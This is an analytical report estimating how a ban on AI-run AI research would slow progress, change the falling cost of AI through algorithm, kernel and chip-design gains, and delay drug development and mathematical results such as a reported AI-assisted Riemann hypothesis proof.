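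The staff surveys deserve less weight. Developers in METR's early trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, asks for basic details such as the question asked and how long people spent answering.

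Experiments that measure how much AI helps developers have become harder to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems with METR's second trial. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and those who used several agents at once could not reliably say how long a task took. The refusals probably made AI look less useful than it is, since the people who gain most from it are the most likely to stay away.

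Even a correct uplift figure is much larger than the resulting speed-up in AI progress. Under Greenblatt's formula for labour and computing, Kwa's uplift of 2.5 speeds up software progress by a factor of only about 1.7. A model's capabilities depend on the amount of computing used to train it as well as on its training methods, and that computing does not grow faster when researchers write code faster. If software supplied between half and two thirds of earlier progress, a 1.7-fold speed-up in software raises the overall pace, which is what a ban would slow, to between 1.3 and 1.5 times its earlier rate, even though the amount of code has increased eightfold.

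That result is about the right size for spring 2026. In one version of their model, Lifland and colleagues use 1.2 for AI's effect on the pace of progress in May. Uplift would need to have grown very quickly over the summer to reach their 1.7 in November, and the staff polls do at least show it rising.

### Computing for experiments

How much progress a ban would give up in later years depends largely on whether a shortage of computing power would have held back AI research anyway. Economists model this with a production function, a formula that relates the inputs of a process to its output. Here, people or AI systems supply the ideas and code, and chips run the experiments that show which ideas work.

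In the strictest version, research needs labour and chips in fixed proportions. Once every chip is busy, extra labour only adds to the experiments waiting to run, so a ban on AI labour would barely slow progress. At the other extreme, better labour can replace chips, because a good researcher learns more from one small experiment than a poor one learns from ten large ones. Greenblatt's formula lies between the two. Extra labour always helps, but by less each time, and doubling the speed of software progress with the same computing requires an uplift of about 3.5.

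Cotra works backwards from METR's result. If software is the reason capabilities are advancing twice as fast overall, software itself must be advancing perhaps two to three times as fast. If computing and labour matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises her guess to about ten because easy ideas get used up. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the twelvefold speed-up in the staff polls. The match is suggestive at best, because people in the earlier trial misjudged their own speed.

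Several informed forecasts made before METR's report look too low compared with it. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Less than three months before the report, even the most aggressive forecast from Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance that the pace in November would be at least 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's documentation for its Opus 5.5 model came closer in September, with an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

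Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that strong versions of the bottleneck view are wrong, since extra labour has already produced roughly a twofold speed-up without running into a shortage of computing. Tadepalli disagrees, arguing that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to give them more computing for experiments, roughly in proportion. He calculates that counting this extra computing brings AI's share of the speed-up below 50%. METR's confident finding about training computing doesn't resolve this disagreement, because a lab can give its researchers many more chips for experiments while the final training runs grow at their usual rate.

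If Tadepalli is right, Davidson's test did not isolate the effect of one input, because both grew. The loss from a ban would not necessarily shrink to match the lower share, though. Anthropic would have had less reason to buy or set aside the extra computing power for research if AI had not made its researchers faster, and after a ban it might well use some of the chips to serve customers instead. The 50% column in the table applies if labs keep all the extra chips on research. The more chips they move elsewhere, the closer the loss comes to the 80% column.

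Future progress is even harder to predict. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing could start to slow progress somewhat later, and that some improvements may only show up in very large training runs, which more labour cannot replace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

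If AI raised the pace to 3 and everything else stayed the same, the pace under a ban would still be 1.18, and a year's progress would take about 30 months. Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress, a leading company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. A year's progress would then take far longer than 19 months under a ban. They wrote their forecast within days of METR's report and warn that it may contain modelling errors. If limits on computing power keep the pace near 2 instead, the table's central row would stay about right for years.

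### What people and chips could make up

After a ban on AI-run AI research, researchers would go back to writing their own code. They would run fewer experiments but presumably drop the least promising ones first, so progress would fall by a smaller percentage than the number of experiments. Before 2025, Anthropic's researchers similarly skipped ideas that took too long to code.

Labs could also hire more researchers. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling a lab's research staff would do as much as an uplift of 2 if the new researchers were as good as the existing ones and lost no time to coordination. In practice, hiring would achieve less. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to letting every researcher do ten days of work in each calendar day, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched this by hiring any number of people. Ten times as many researchers would still have to wait for each other's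 results, and every lab would be trying to hire from the same small pool.

Extra chips could replace more of the lost labour, but the number needed depends heavily on the uplift. By the same formula, a lab that loses an uplift of 2.5 needs about three times as much research computing to keep its software progress at the same speed, and a lab that loses an uplift of 10 needs about seventeen times as much. Kwa estimates that computing grows threefold a year, which roughly matches the smaller increase, but that growth would happen without a ban too. Only computing that labs add to research because of the ban would make up for the lost labour, such as the chips that now run their research agents, or chips they buy with money they would have spent on something else.

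The first months would probably be the slowest. One Anthropic employee said in June that they hadn't written any code for about five months, and some developers refused to join METR's second trial because they didn't want to give up AI, even for part of a paid study. People may also struggle to maintain codebases that agents wrote, especially if nobody has read them closely.

A less obvious reason to expect b to be low at first is that AI may have used up the easier improvements ahead of schedule. Human researchers would then face harder problems than they would have reached without AI, with about the same number of people. Their pace could fall below that of 2024 and 2025 until staff and computing grew enough to make up for the harder problems. METR's figures imply that a ban would leave a pace of 1.18, slightly faster than in those years, but if its 80% is right, 1.18 is probably too high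 for the first year or two.

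## Algorithms, chips and the falling cost of AI

AI research makes models cheaper as well as more capable, so a ban that slowed it would leave people paying more for things AI can already do. AI systems find some of these savings themselves by improving training algorithms, the code that runs on AI chips and the chips' circuits. These gains are easier to measure than most of AI's other contributions to research, because a computer can time a program and check its answers.

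### AlphaEvolve and its predecessors

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, built AlphaEvolve to improve programs by trial and selection. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A person writes instructions and supplies a first version of the program and an evaluator, a second program that scores every attempt. AlphaEvolve puts some earlier attempts from a database into a prompt, and language models generate changes to the code. The evaluator runs each changed program and rejects those that give wrong answers. The best of the rest go into the database for use in the next round. AlphaEvolve also keeps some programs that differ from the best ones in length or complexity, because a search that only varied its current best program could easily get stuck.

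Building the evaluator takes more human work than this suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. But when Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, most experiments took only hours to prepare, and it beat the best known solution in about 20% of cases.

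Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) also reports the system's savings at Google. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. A better way of splitting up large matrix multiplications made an important piece of code for Gemini, Google's main AI model, 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so that code must have taken up about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU, Google's own AI chip.

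Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so even 0.7% of that spending is about $70 million.

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, so the shorter Gemini training time is a small example of AI improving its own development. The feedback is weak, though, because training Gemini 1% faster doesn't make it noticeably better at finding further speedups.

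AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of numbers using 48 multiplications, which also works for complex numbers. The school method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. This is a real discovery about a problem people had studied for half a century, but it saves only 2% of the multiplications in Strassen's method, and the 23% speed-up for Gemini did not come from it.

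Later gains vary much more in size. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that engineers now regularly use the system in designing the next TPUs. In two days it found better rules for what a chip should keep in its fast memory, which had previously taken people months. It also cut unnecessary writing to storage in one of Google's main databases by 20%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's code had presumably received far less expert attention than Gemini's, which left more room for improvement. Google put AlphaEvolve on general sale to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

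Its predecessors each handled one kind of problem. AlphaTensor (2022) looked for ways to multiply matrices, and for 4×4 matrices it beat the record only in binary arithmetic. AlphaDev (2023) found faster routines for sorting very short lists, which engineers added to a standard C++ library. AlphaChip, which Google researchers described in *Nature* in 2021, arranges the large blocks of a chip's layout, and Google has used it on several generations of TPU.

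Researchers dispute whether AlphaChip beats older methods. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt it and found that conventional tools often did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that the group had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had given it far less computing power. *Nature* investigated the complaints and let Google's paper stand, with an addendum.

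### Code for AI chips

A kernel is a short program that carries out one operation on a chip. AI companies run the same few kernels an enormous number of times, so a faster kernel lets each chip do more work.

AlphaEvolve's language models only propose changes, while a fixed procedure decides what to show them and when to test. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia let an AI agent make those decisions too. They gave it the hard task of speeding up attention, the operation by which a language model relates each word to the others. The agent could read chip manuals, its own earlier versions and the source code of FlashAttention-4, the leading open-source attention kernel. It saved a new version only if the answers were correct and it ran at least as fast as the best version so far.

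In seven days without human help, the agent explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions. Its final kernel was up to 3.5% faster than Nvidia's own and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, each of which had taken experts months. On one type of attention with shorter inputs, the difference was within measurement noise. The agent then adapted its kernel to a common variant of attention in 30 minutes, and the result was up to 7% faster than Nvidia's kernel for that variant. The agent ran on a Claude model from early 2026, so current models may well do better.

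Agents speed up code much more when experts haven't already spent months on it. For a less common form of attention, the same Nvidia agent's code ran up to 4.1 times as fast as an existing open-source library. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a Meta system that made production workloads 1.25 to 17 times as fast and cut development time from weeks to hours.

The most spectacular numbers depend on weak baselines. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents wrote a kernel that ran 1,101 times as fast as a version in PyTorch, a general-purpose framework that is not expected to be fast at this task. An existing specialist library was already 52 times as fast as PyTorch, so the agents' gain over good code was about 21-fold, which is still large.

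Other tests had weaker results. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) took 30 operations from records of a working cluster and gave them to six frontier coding agents, which reached at most about 10% of the speed the hardware allows in theory. Most of the gap came from missing specialist knowledge. An agent with a library of expert notes and reference code did much better, and in one case study it matched or beat hand-tuned kernels. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, also found that agents with expert guidance wrote faster kernels than those without it.

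If a ban covered this work, experts would keep tuning the most important kernels and would probably get within a few percent of what agents achieve. The larger loss would be in the many less common operations and newer chips, because too few people can write fast kernels to cover them all.

### Chip design

Designing a chip means turning a description of what it should do into a detailed circuit and then into a physical layout that a factory can print. In March 2026, *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported that the team's agent had done all of this for a small processor in 12 hours, starting from a 219-word specification. The processor performs about as well as a cheap laptop chip from 2011. Some people in the industry suspected that the underlying models had seen similar open-source designs in training. By May, a new version of the agent had taken 80 hours to design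 a harder chip, an accelerator for running AI models (*Design Conductor 2.0*, 2026).

Startups have since announced more ambitious designs. Architect Labs said in August that two human architects wrote the specification for its AI accelerator, Redwood, and that its AI system designed and verified the rest in under two weeks. The design runs on a reprogrammable chip, a common way to test a circuit before manufacturing it. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) describes Frostbite, an agent-designed processor that delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simpler kind of core. On the 15 workloads without AI tuning, the figure was 3.83. These tests also came before manufacture, and a finished chip can be slower or use more power than it did in simulation.

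OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is further along. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom had the design ready for the factory in about nine months, according to *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Huxiu puts the usual design cycle at 18 to 24 months and credits AI with shortening it to less than a year. Nine months is fast for a first chip, but an experienced partner and a very large budget must have helped too.

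Faster design matters because chips improve quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing a dollar buys in AI chips grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a generation of chips that arrives nine months sooner gives buyers about 35% more computing per dollar for those nine months. A ban that stopped AI-run chip design could deprive buyers of up to that much, but not immediately, because factories will be making chips from existing designs for a while. Conventional design software, which already automates a great deal, would presumably stay legal.

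### Why prices fall

Better algorithms and chips eventually affect what people pay for AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks at different dates. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games such as chess and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. In one extreme case, the cost of scoring 75% on PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

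The price of reaching a given score falls fastest at first, at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach it and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

Other measures show prices falling more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that list prices per token (a short piece of text), adjusted for model quality, fell only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Most of the disagreement arises because Zhu tracks the whole range of models on sale, while Epoch AI tracks the cheapest one that does the job, which is the better guide for a customer willing to switch. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but he had usable data on only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate and says he cannot test that estimate.

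*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives the best breakdown of the causes of the fall, which it puts at 5- to 10-fold a year. It compares price trends for all models with those for open-weight models. Competition keeps open-weight prices close to the cost of computing, so if prices in general fall faster, the difference is probably due to shrinking profit margins. The paper then removes the effect of falling chip prices and attributes the remainder to better algorithms. Its estimates imply the following yearly factors, which multiply to give the total.

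| Cause | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms, including smaller models trained on larger ones | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The estimates are very uncertain. For mathematics, the total could be anywhere from about 5 to 26. The method also can't show whether companies are selling at a loss. Nils Lehr, in a comment under Roodman and Bye's article, asked how much of the fall comes from investors subsidising users, and nobody has given a good answer.

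"Better algorithms" includes *distillation*, in which developers train a small model to reproduce the answers of a large one. The small model needs far less computing for each answer and keeps much of the large model's ability. Gundlach and colleagues don't measure distillation separately, but they suggest it may be one reason prices fall faster at higher levels of performance.

### The part that comes from AI-run research

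A ban would mainly slow the improvement in algorithms, and people did most of that research until recently. It would not affect competition, and would affect chips only slowly. Gundlach and colleagues' data end in November 2025, when coding agents had only just become useful enough to speed up research much. So the 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in cost is roughly what the industry achieved without AI-run research.

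Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, estimates that training GPT-2, the language model OpenAI built in 2019, cost about $43,000 at the time. By early 2026 he could train a model of the same class for about $73, a more than 500-fold reduction. The cost fell about 2.5-fold a year for seven years, mostly because people developed better chips, data and training methods.

AlphaEvolve's gains also look modest next to this trend. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they cut the cost of a task by 1% every three or four days. It takes many discoveries that each shorten training by 1% to change the price of AI noticeably. Coding agents that help with every experiment probably matter more than any dedicated search program, but nobody has published an estimate of their effect on prices.

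Some evidence suggests that AI costs fell faster in 2026. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a post by the scientific software company CatalystNeuro, used measured costs per task and found in August that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. But Zhu's index did not fall between January and July. The two measure different things, so both could be right.

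A ban's effect on the 13-fold rate depends on how much AI help is already in it. Suppose the rate reflects the full speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic. Chips account for a factor of about 1.5, which leaves 8.7 for everything else. If a ban cut the pace of progress from 1.9 to 1.18 and everything else slowed in proportion, that 8.7 would become 3.8, and prices would fall a little less than sixfold a year. This estimate is pessimistic because it also slows the part of the price decline that comes from competition.

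But the 13-fold figure in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) is an average from 2023 onwards, and AI did little of the research for most of that period. A ban that only returned most of the research to humans might leave prices falling about as fast as that average. The ban would then give up the faster fall that AI would have brought, perhaps something like CatalystNeuro's 30-fold.

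Two features of a ban could make things worse than in either case. If it covered AI-written training data, as some of the proposals might, developers could lose distillation, which they used long before they had research agents. If it stopped new frontier models, there would be no new large models to distil from. But companies that are behind would catch up with the leaders, and the extra competition would push prices down.

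### A task that costs $10,000 today

Suppose it costs a company $10,000 today to have AI check a large archive of contracts to a fixed standard. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the same job will cost about $59 in two years ($10,000 ÷ 13²). The 8-fold and 4-fold rates in this table are assumptions about what a ban might do, and nobody has measured either. The pessimistic calculation above falls between them.

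| Yearly fall in price | After one year | After two years | Time until the price reaches $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Epoch AI's estimate) | $769 | $59 | 22 months |
| 8-fold (assumed) | $1,250 | $156 | 27 months |
| 4-fold (assumed) | $2,500 | $625 | 40 months |

After two years, a task that costs the company $10,000 today would cost about $625 with the ban, at the 4-fold rate, and $59 without it, at the 13-fold rate. A critic of the ban could point out that the first price is over ten times the second. A supporter could reply that the company would still save $9,375 instead of $9,941, so it gives up only 6% of the saving. Both are correct, but the supporter's figure is the relevant one for a company that would pay today's price anyway.

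The last column matters more for someone who can spend only $100. They can't buy the task until its price falls that far, so a ban makes them wait another 5 or 18 months. Most of the benefit a ban gives up would probably have gone to buyers like this, because a task has far more uses at $100 than at $10,000.

The constant rates are a simplification. If prices fall steeply at first mainly because an early premium wears off, a ban would hardly slow the fall for abilities that models have just reached. It would delay the abilities that models haven't reached yet and the price falls that follow.

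### Who gains, and why total spending rises

Low prices help most when an adequate model has to repeat a task thousands of times, such as screening scientific papers or answering routine questions for a small business. They also help people with little money, including patients of poorer clinics. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Running that many agents on expensive models would not be feasible.

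Users of the best models gain less from falling costs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model led a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the leading models were larger and reasoned more before answering. They worry that small academic groups can no longer afford to test such models. A ban that slowed efficiency research would make this problem worse, unless it also kept those larger models from appearing.

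Part of what buyers gain when AI prices fall comes out of sellers' profits. If competition forces a company to halve its price, its customers gain what it loses, and the AI uses as much computing as before. An estimate of what society as a whole would lose from a ban should therefore count only the computing saved by better algorithms and chips.

Spending on AI has risen even as AI has become cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. If the price of a task falls 13-fold and people buy 20 times as many tasks, spending rises by about half. New abilities also attract customers, so falling prices explain only some of the growth.

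Energy use can rise for the same reason. Each task needs less electricity as algorithms and chips improve, but the savings make it profitable to install more chips and run them more. If demand stays this responsive, a ban would lower AI's total electricity use, even though each task would take more electricity than without one. Supporters of a ban could count that as a benefit, though much of the reduction would come from people going without AI's help.

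## Medicine and science

People who want AI to advance quickly often give medicine as the main reason. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, the kind of loss that even a short delay causes.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who recently co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence, argues in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that superintelligence could make it possible to cure all diseases and to produce plenty for everyone without destroying more ecosystems. He writes about children dying of leukaemia, parents with Alzheimer's disease, and the many people who lack healthy food, clean water or schooling.

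Amodei and Clune both have a stake in companies that a ban would restrict. Amodei still wants to slow AI down somewhat, because he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. Clune thinks people will eventually build self-improving AI, whatever anyone does. If he is right, a ban would delay the cures he hopes for but not prevent them. The length of the delay depends on *s*, the share of the wait for a cure that depends on AI progress. For most drugs, *s* is probably well below a half, because better AI does little to shorten clinical trials.

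### Hypotheses and candidate drugs

A new drug starts with a hypothesis about a disease, usually that blocking or boosting a particular protein (the drug's *target*) would help. Chemists then look for a candidate, a compound that acts on the target and that the body can absorb and tolerate. Researchers test the candidate on cells and animals, then in three phases of trials in people. If a regulator approves the drug, doctors then have to start prescribing it.

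AI already helps with the early steps of drug development. One well-documented example is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how an AI system picked out a protein called TNIK as the target and AI tools then generated a compound to block it. Insilico went from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug in about 18 months.

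*AI Meets IPF*, a post from Insilico, reports that the company takes an average of 13 months to get from the start of a project to a drug candidate, against an industry average of two and a half to four years. These are the company's own figures, and it can choose projects that suit its software. Taken at face value, they mean that existing AI saves between one and a half and three years, and that better AI could save at most another 13 months at this stage.

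The time needed to find a good hypothesis is much harder to estimate. Earlier drug targets for pulmonary fibrosis looked plausible but did not lead to effective treatments, and for some diseases such failures have continued for decades. A much stronger AI model might be able to explain why these targets failed.

However, many laboratories already have more ideas than they can test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

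Saving seven hours in a 45-hour week would let a scientist do about a fifth more work. The true gain could be smaller, because people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, as METR's early trial with software developers showed. AI also helps less in the laboratory, according to *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026). *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use.

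OpenAI asked 250 scientists to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6% expected AI to bring it sooner. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that this is a forecast and doesn't show that AI has sped up research.

A laboratory with a growing backlog of untested hypotheses would gain much more from a model that could identify the few worth testing than from one that generated more. The effect of AI progress on this step therefore depends mostly on whether models get better at judging ideas, which is also where they have been weakest in AI research.

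### Trials of AI-designed drugs

Phase 1 trials test a drug's safety and dose in 20 to 100 people over several months. Phase 2 trials look for signs that it works in up to several hundred patients, over several months to two years. Phase 3 trials compare it with an alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* takes these figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), along with pass rates of about 70% for phase 1, 33% for phase 2 and 25–30% for phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three phases.

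A phase 1 trial first tested rentosertib in 78 healthy people. Its phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients, enrolled 71 people at 22 sites in China. For 12 weeks, they took either a placebo or rentosertib on one of three dosing schedules, along with their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, but the investigators also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. BiopharmaTrend, an industry news site, reports that this volume rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group.

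This evidence is encouraging but weak, because each group had only about 18 patients. The medical news site AJMC gives a 95% confidence interval for the placebo group from a loss of 116.1 ml to a gain of 75.6 ml, a range wider than the 119 ml difference between the groups. Quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, and a few patients had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium. The investigators asked for longer trials with more patients from more varied backgrounds.

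In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in what it calls the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. About 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will take rentosertib or a placebo for a year. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, and a lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial starts if all goes well.

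The rentosertib trial took 37 months, twice as long as Insilico needed to find both the target and the candidate. Better AI can't shorten the 12 months of treatment much, because pulmonary fibrosis develops slowly and doctors need time to see a difference. Boehringer Ingelheim's phase 3 trial of its drug nerandomilast for the same disease also lasted 52 weeks, with 1,177 patients in 36 countries, according to AJMC (2025). The other 25 months of the rentosertib trial presumably went mostly to recruiting patients.

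A more effective drug could shorten recruitment for a trial. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. If it takes two years to recruit 320 patients, it should take about six months to recruit 80. This is probably the best reason to think that AI could speed up trials without lowering the standard of proof. But the trial also has to find side effects. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, doctors must give the drug to about 3,000 people, however well it works.

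Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is much closer to the market. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by assessing more than 13,000 compounds with physics-based simulation and machine learning. People dispute whether this makes it an AI-designed drug. Nimbus's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug" for a compound the company identified in 2020, and the drug's target was already well known.

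In two large trials of zasocitinib, 69% to 71% of patients taking the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% of those on placebo. In a further trial of 606 adults (Campbell, 2026, *EADV 2026*), 36.5% of those taking zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% of those taking deucravacitinib, an approved pill with the same target.

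The comparison with deucravacitinib is also the right one for measuring a forgone benefit, because if zasocitinib came a year late, many patients would take the older pill in the meantime. About 23 in every 100 of those patients would miss a year of clear skin because of the delay, rather than the full 36.

The FDA is expected to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). By then, more than six years will have passed since Nimbus identified the compound. AI improved enormously over those years, but it's hard to see how that could have sped up this drug's development much.

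Another candidate is GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that Generate Biomedicines says it "optimized using AI". Generate started giving it to patients in phase 3 in January 2026, eight months before Insilico's trial, so Insilico's claim to be first depends on what counts as generative AI. Generate plans two trials of 786 people each and doesn't expect to finish recruiting until the first half of 2028.

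### A low, a middle and a high estimate

Failed trials may add more to the wait for a cure than any single step does. At the FDA's pass rates, about 16 drugs enter trials for each one that gets through. For a disease such as Alzheimer's, much of the wait has gone to trials of the many drugs that didn't work well enough. Suppose a model explained a disease so well that 66% of the drugs it proposed passed phase 2, instead of 33%. Companies would then need half as many attempts. Even if every trial took as long as before, the wait would shrink, though by less than half, because companies test many drugs at the same time.

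So far there is little evidence that AI has this effect. One early AI drug candidate was dropped in phase 1 and another failed in phase 2a, and no drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026. Too few AI candidates have finished trials to compare pass rates with confidence.

The table below follows a drug that would reach patients in 15 years at the present pace of AI progress. The times for the three phases are round numbers based on the FDA's ranges, with some time added for setting up each trial. The year for approval includes preparing the application. The other times are assumptions. The last three columns, which give the number of years in each step that depend on AI progress, are also assumptions.

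| Step | Years at the present pace | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Candidate drug | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Phase 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phase 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Phase 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Approval | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use by doctors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
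| *s* | | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Delay under a permanent ban | | 11 months | 2.7 years | 5.5 years |

The low case fits a drug like zasocitinib, where researchers know the target and mainly need a good compound. In the middle case, they also need a better hypothesis, and AI helps somewhat with laboratory work and with finding patients for phase 3. The high case is for poorly understood diseases. AI would have to supply the hypothesis, and the drugs would have to work so well that trials could be smaller and fail less often. The middle value of 0.3 seems the most reasonable for a typical new drug, and 0.6 for a drug that treats a disease like Alzheimer's.

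The delays are based on METR's central estimate, with a pace of 1.9 without a ban and 1.18 with one. They assume that biological research speeds up in proportion to AI progress, which nobody has shown. If a model that is twice as good shortens the research by much less than half, these delays are overestimates. A two-year ban would cause a delay of about nine months in all three cases, if it came while researchers were still waiting on AI.

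On this schedule, a drug that enters phase 1 today would reach patients in about eight years. Most new drugs of the next several years are therefore already in or near trials, and a ban that started now would hardly delay them. Patients would feel most of the loss in the mid-2030s and later. Lawmakers could easily overlook a loss that far off, but the lag also means that a short ban could end before it had delayed many treatments that people are now waiting for.

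A ban would give up more if Amodei's forecast is right. If AI could lead to cures for most major diseases in ten years, and six of those years go to trials, approval and use, the other four depend on AI. A permanent ban would add 2.4 years at METR's paces. But the forecast assumes that AI will become far more powerful than it is now, so the pace without a ban could be higher than METR's. If it were 3, the ban would add more than six years.

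The five-year end of his range is hard to reconcile with the length of clinical trials. At the short end of the FDA's ranges, the three phases and a priority review take roughly two and a half to three years, which leaves about two years to find candidates for most major diseases and test them on animals. Five years is more plausible if "cure" means a treatment that works in the first patients who receive it rather than one doctors can prescribe.

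### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has no clinical trials, so how long people wait for results depends much more on AI. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a conjecture that would tightly limit how far the count of primes below any given number can differ from a known approximation. Mathematicians tried to prove it for 167 years. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it.

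According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started with an easier version of the problem and then steered Claude towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof also covers a generalisation of the hypothesis to a family of related functions.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. This is probably more Lean code than people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A group of independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers and announced the next day that every step was valid.

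Checking the proof took about a day, while the phase 3 trial of rentosertib will take three years. For a proof like this, *s* is close to 1, because little else is needed once a mathematician and a model are good enough to find it.

But the delay depends on *s* × *T*, so it can be short even when *s* is high. In August, Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, though it found a related new result, as Anthropic reported at the time. If better AI made the proof possible by November, those three months of progress would have taken nearly five under a ban, at METR's paces. The proof would have come only about two months late, because *T* was already very short. For a conjecture that AI won't be able to prove for another ten years even without a ban, a permanent ban would add six years.

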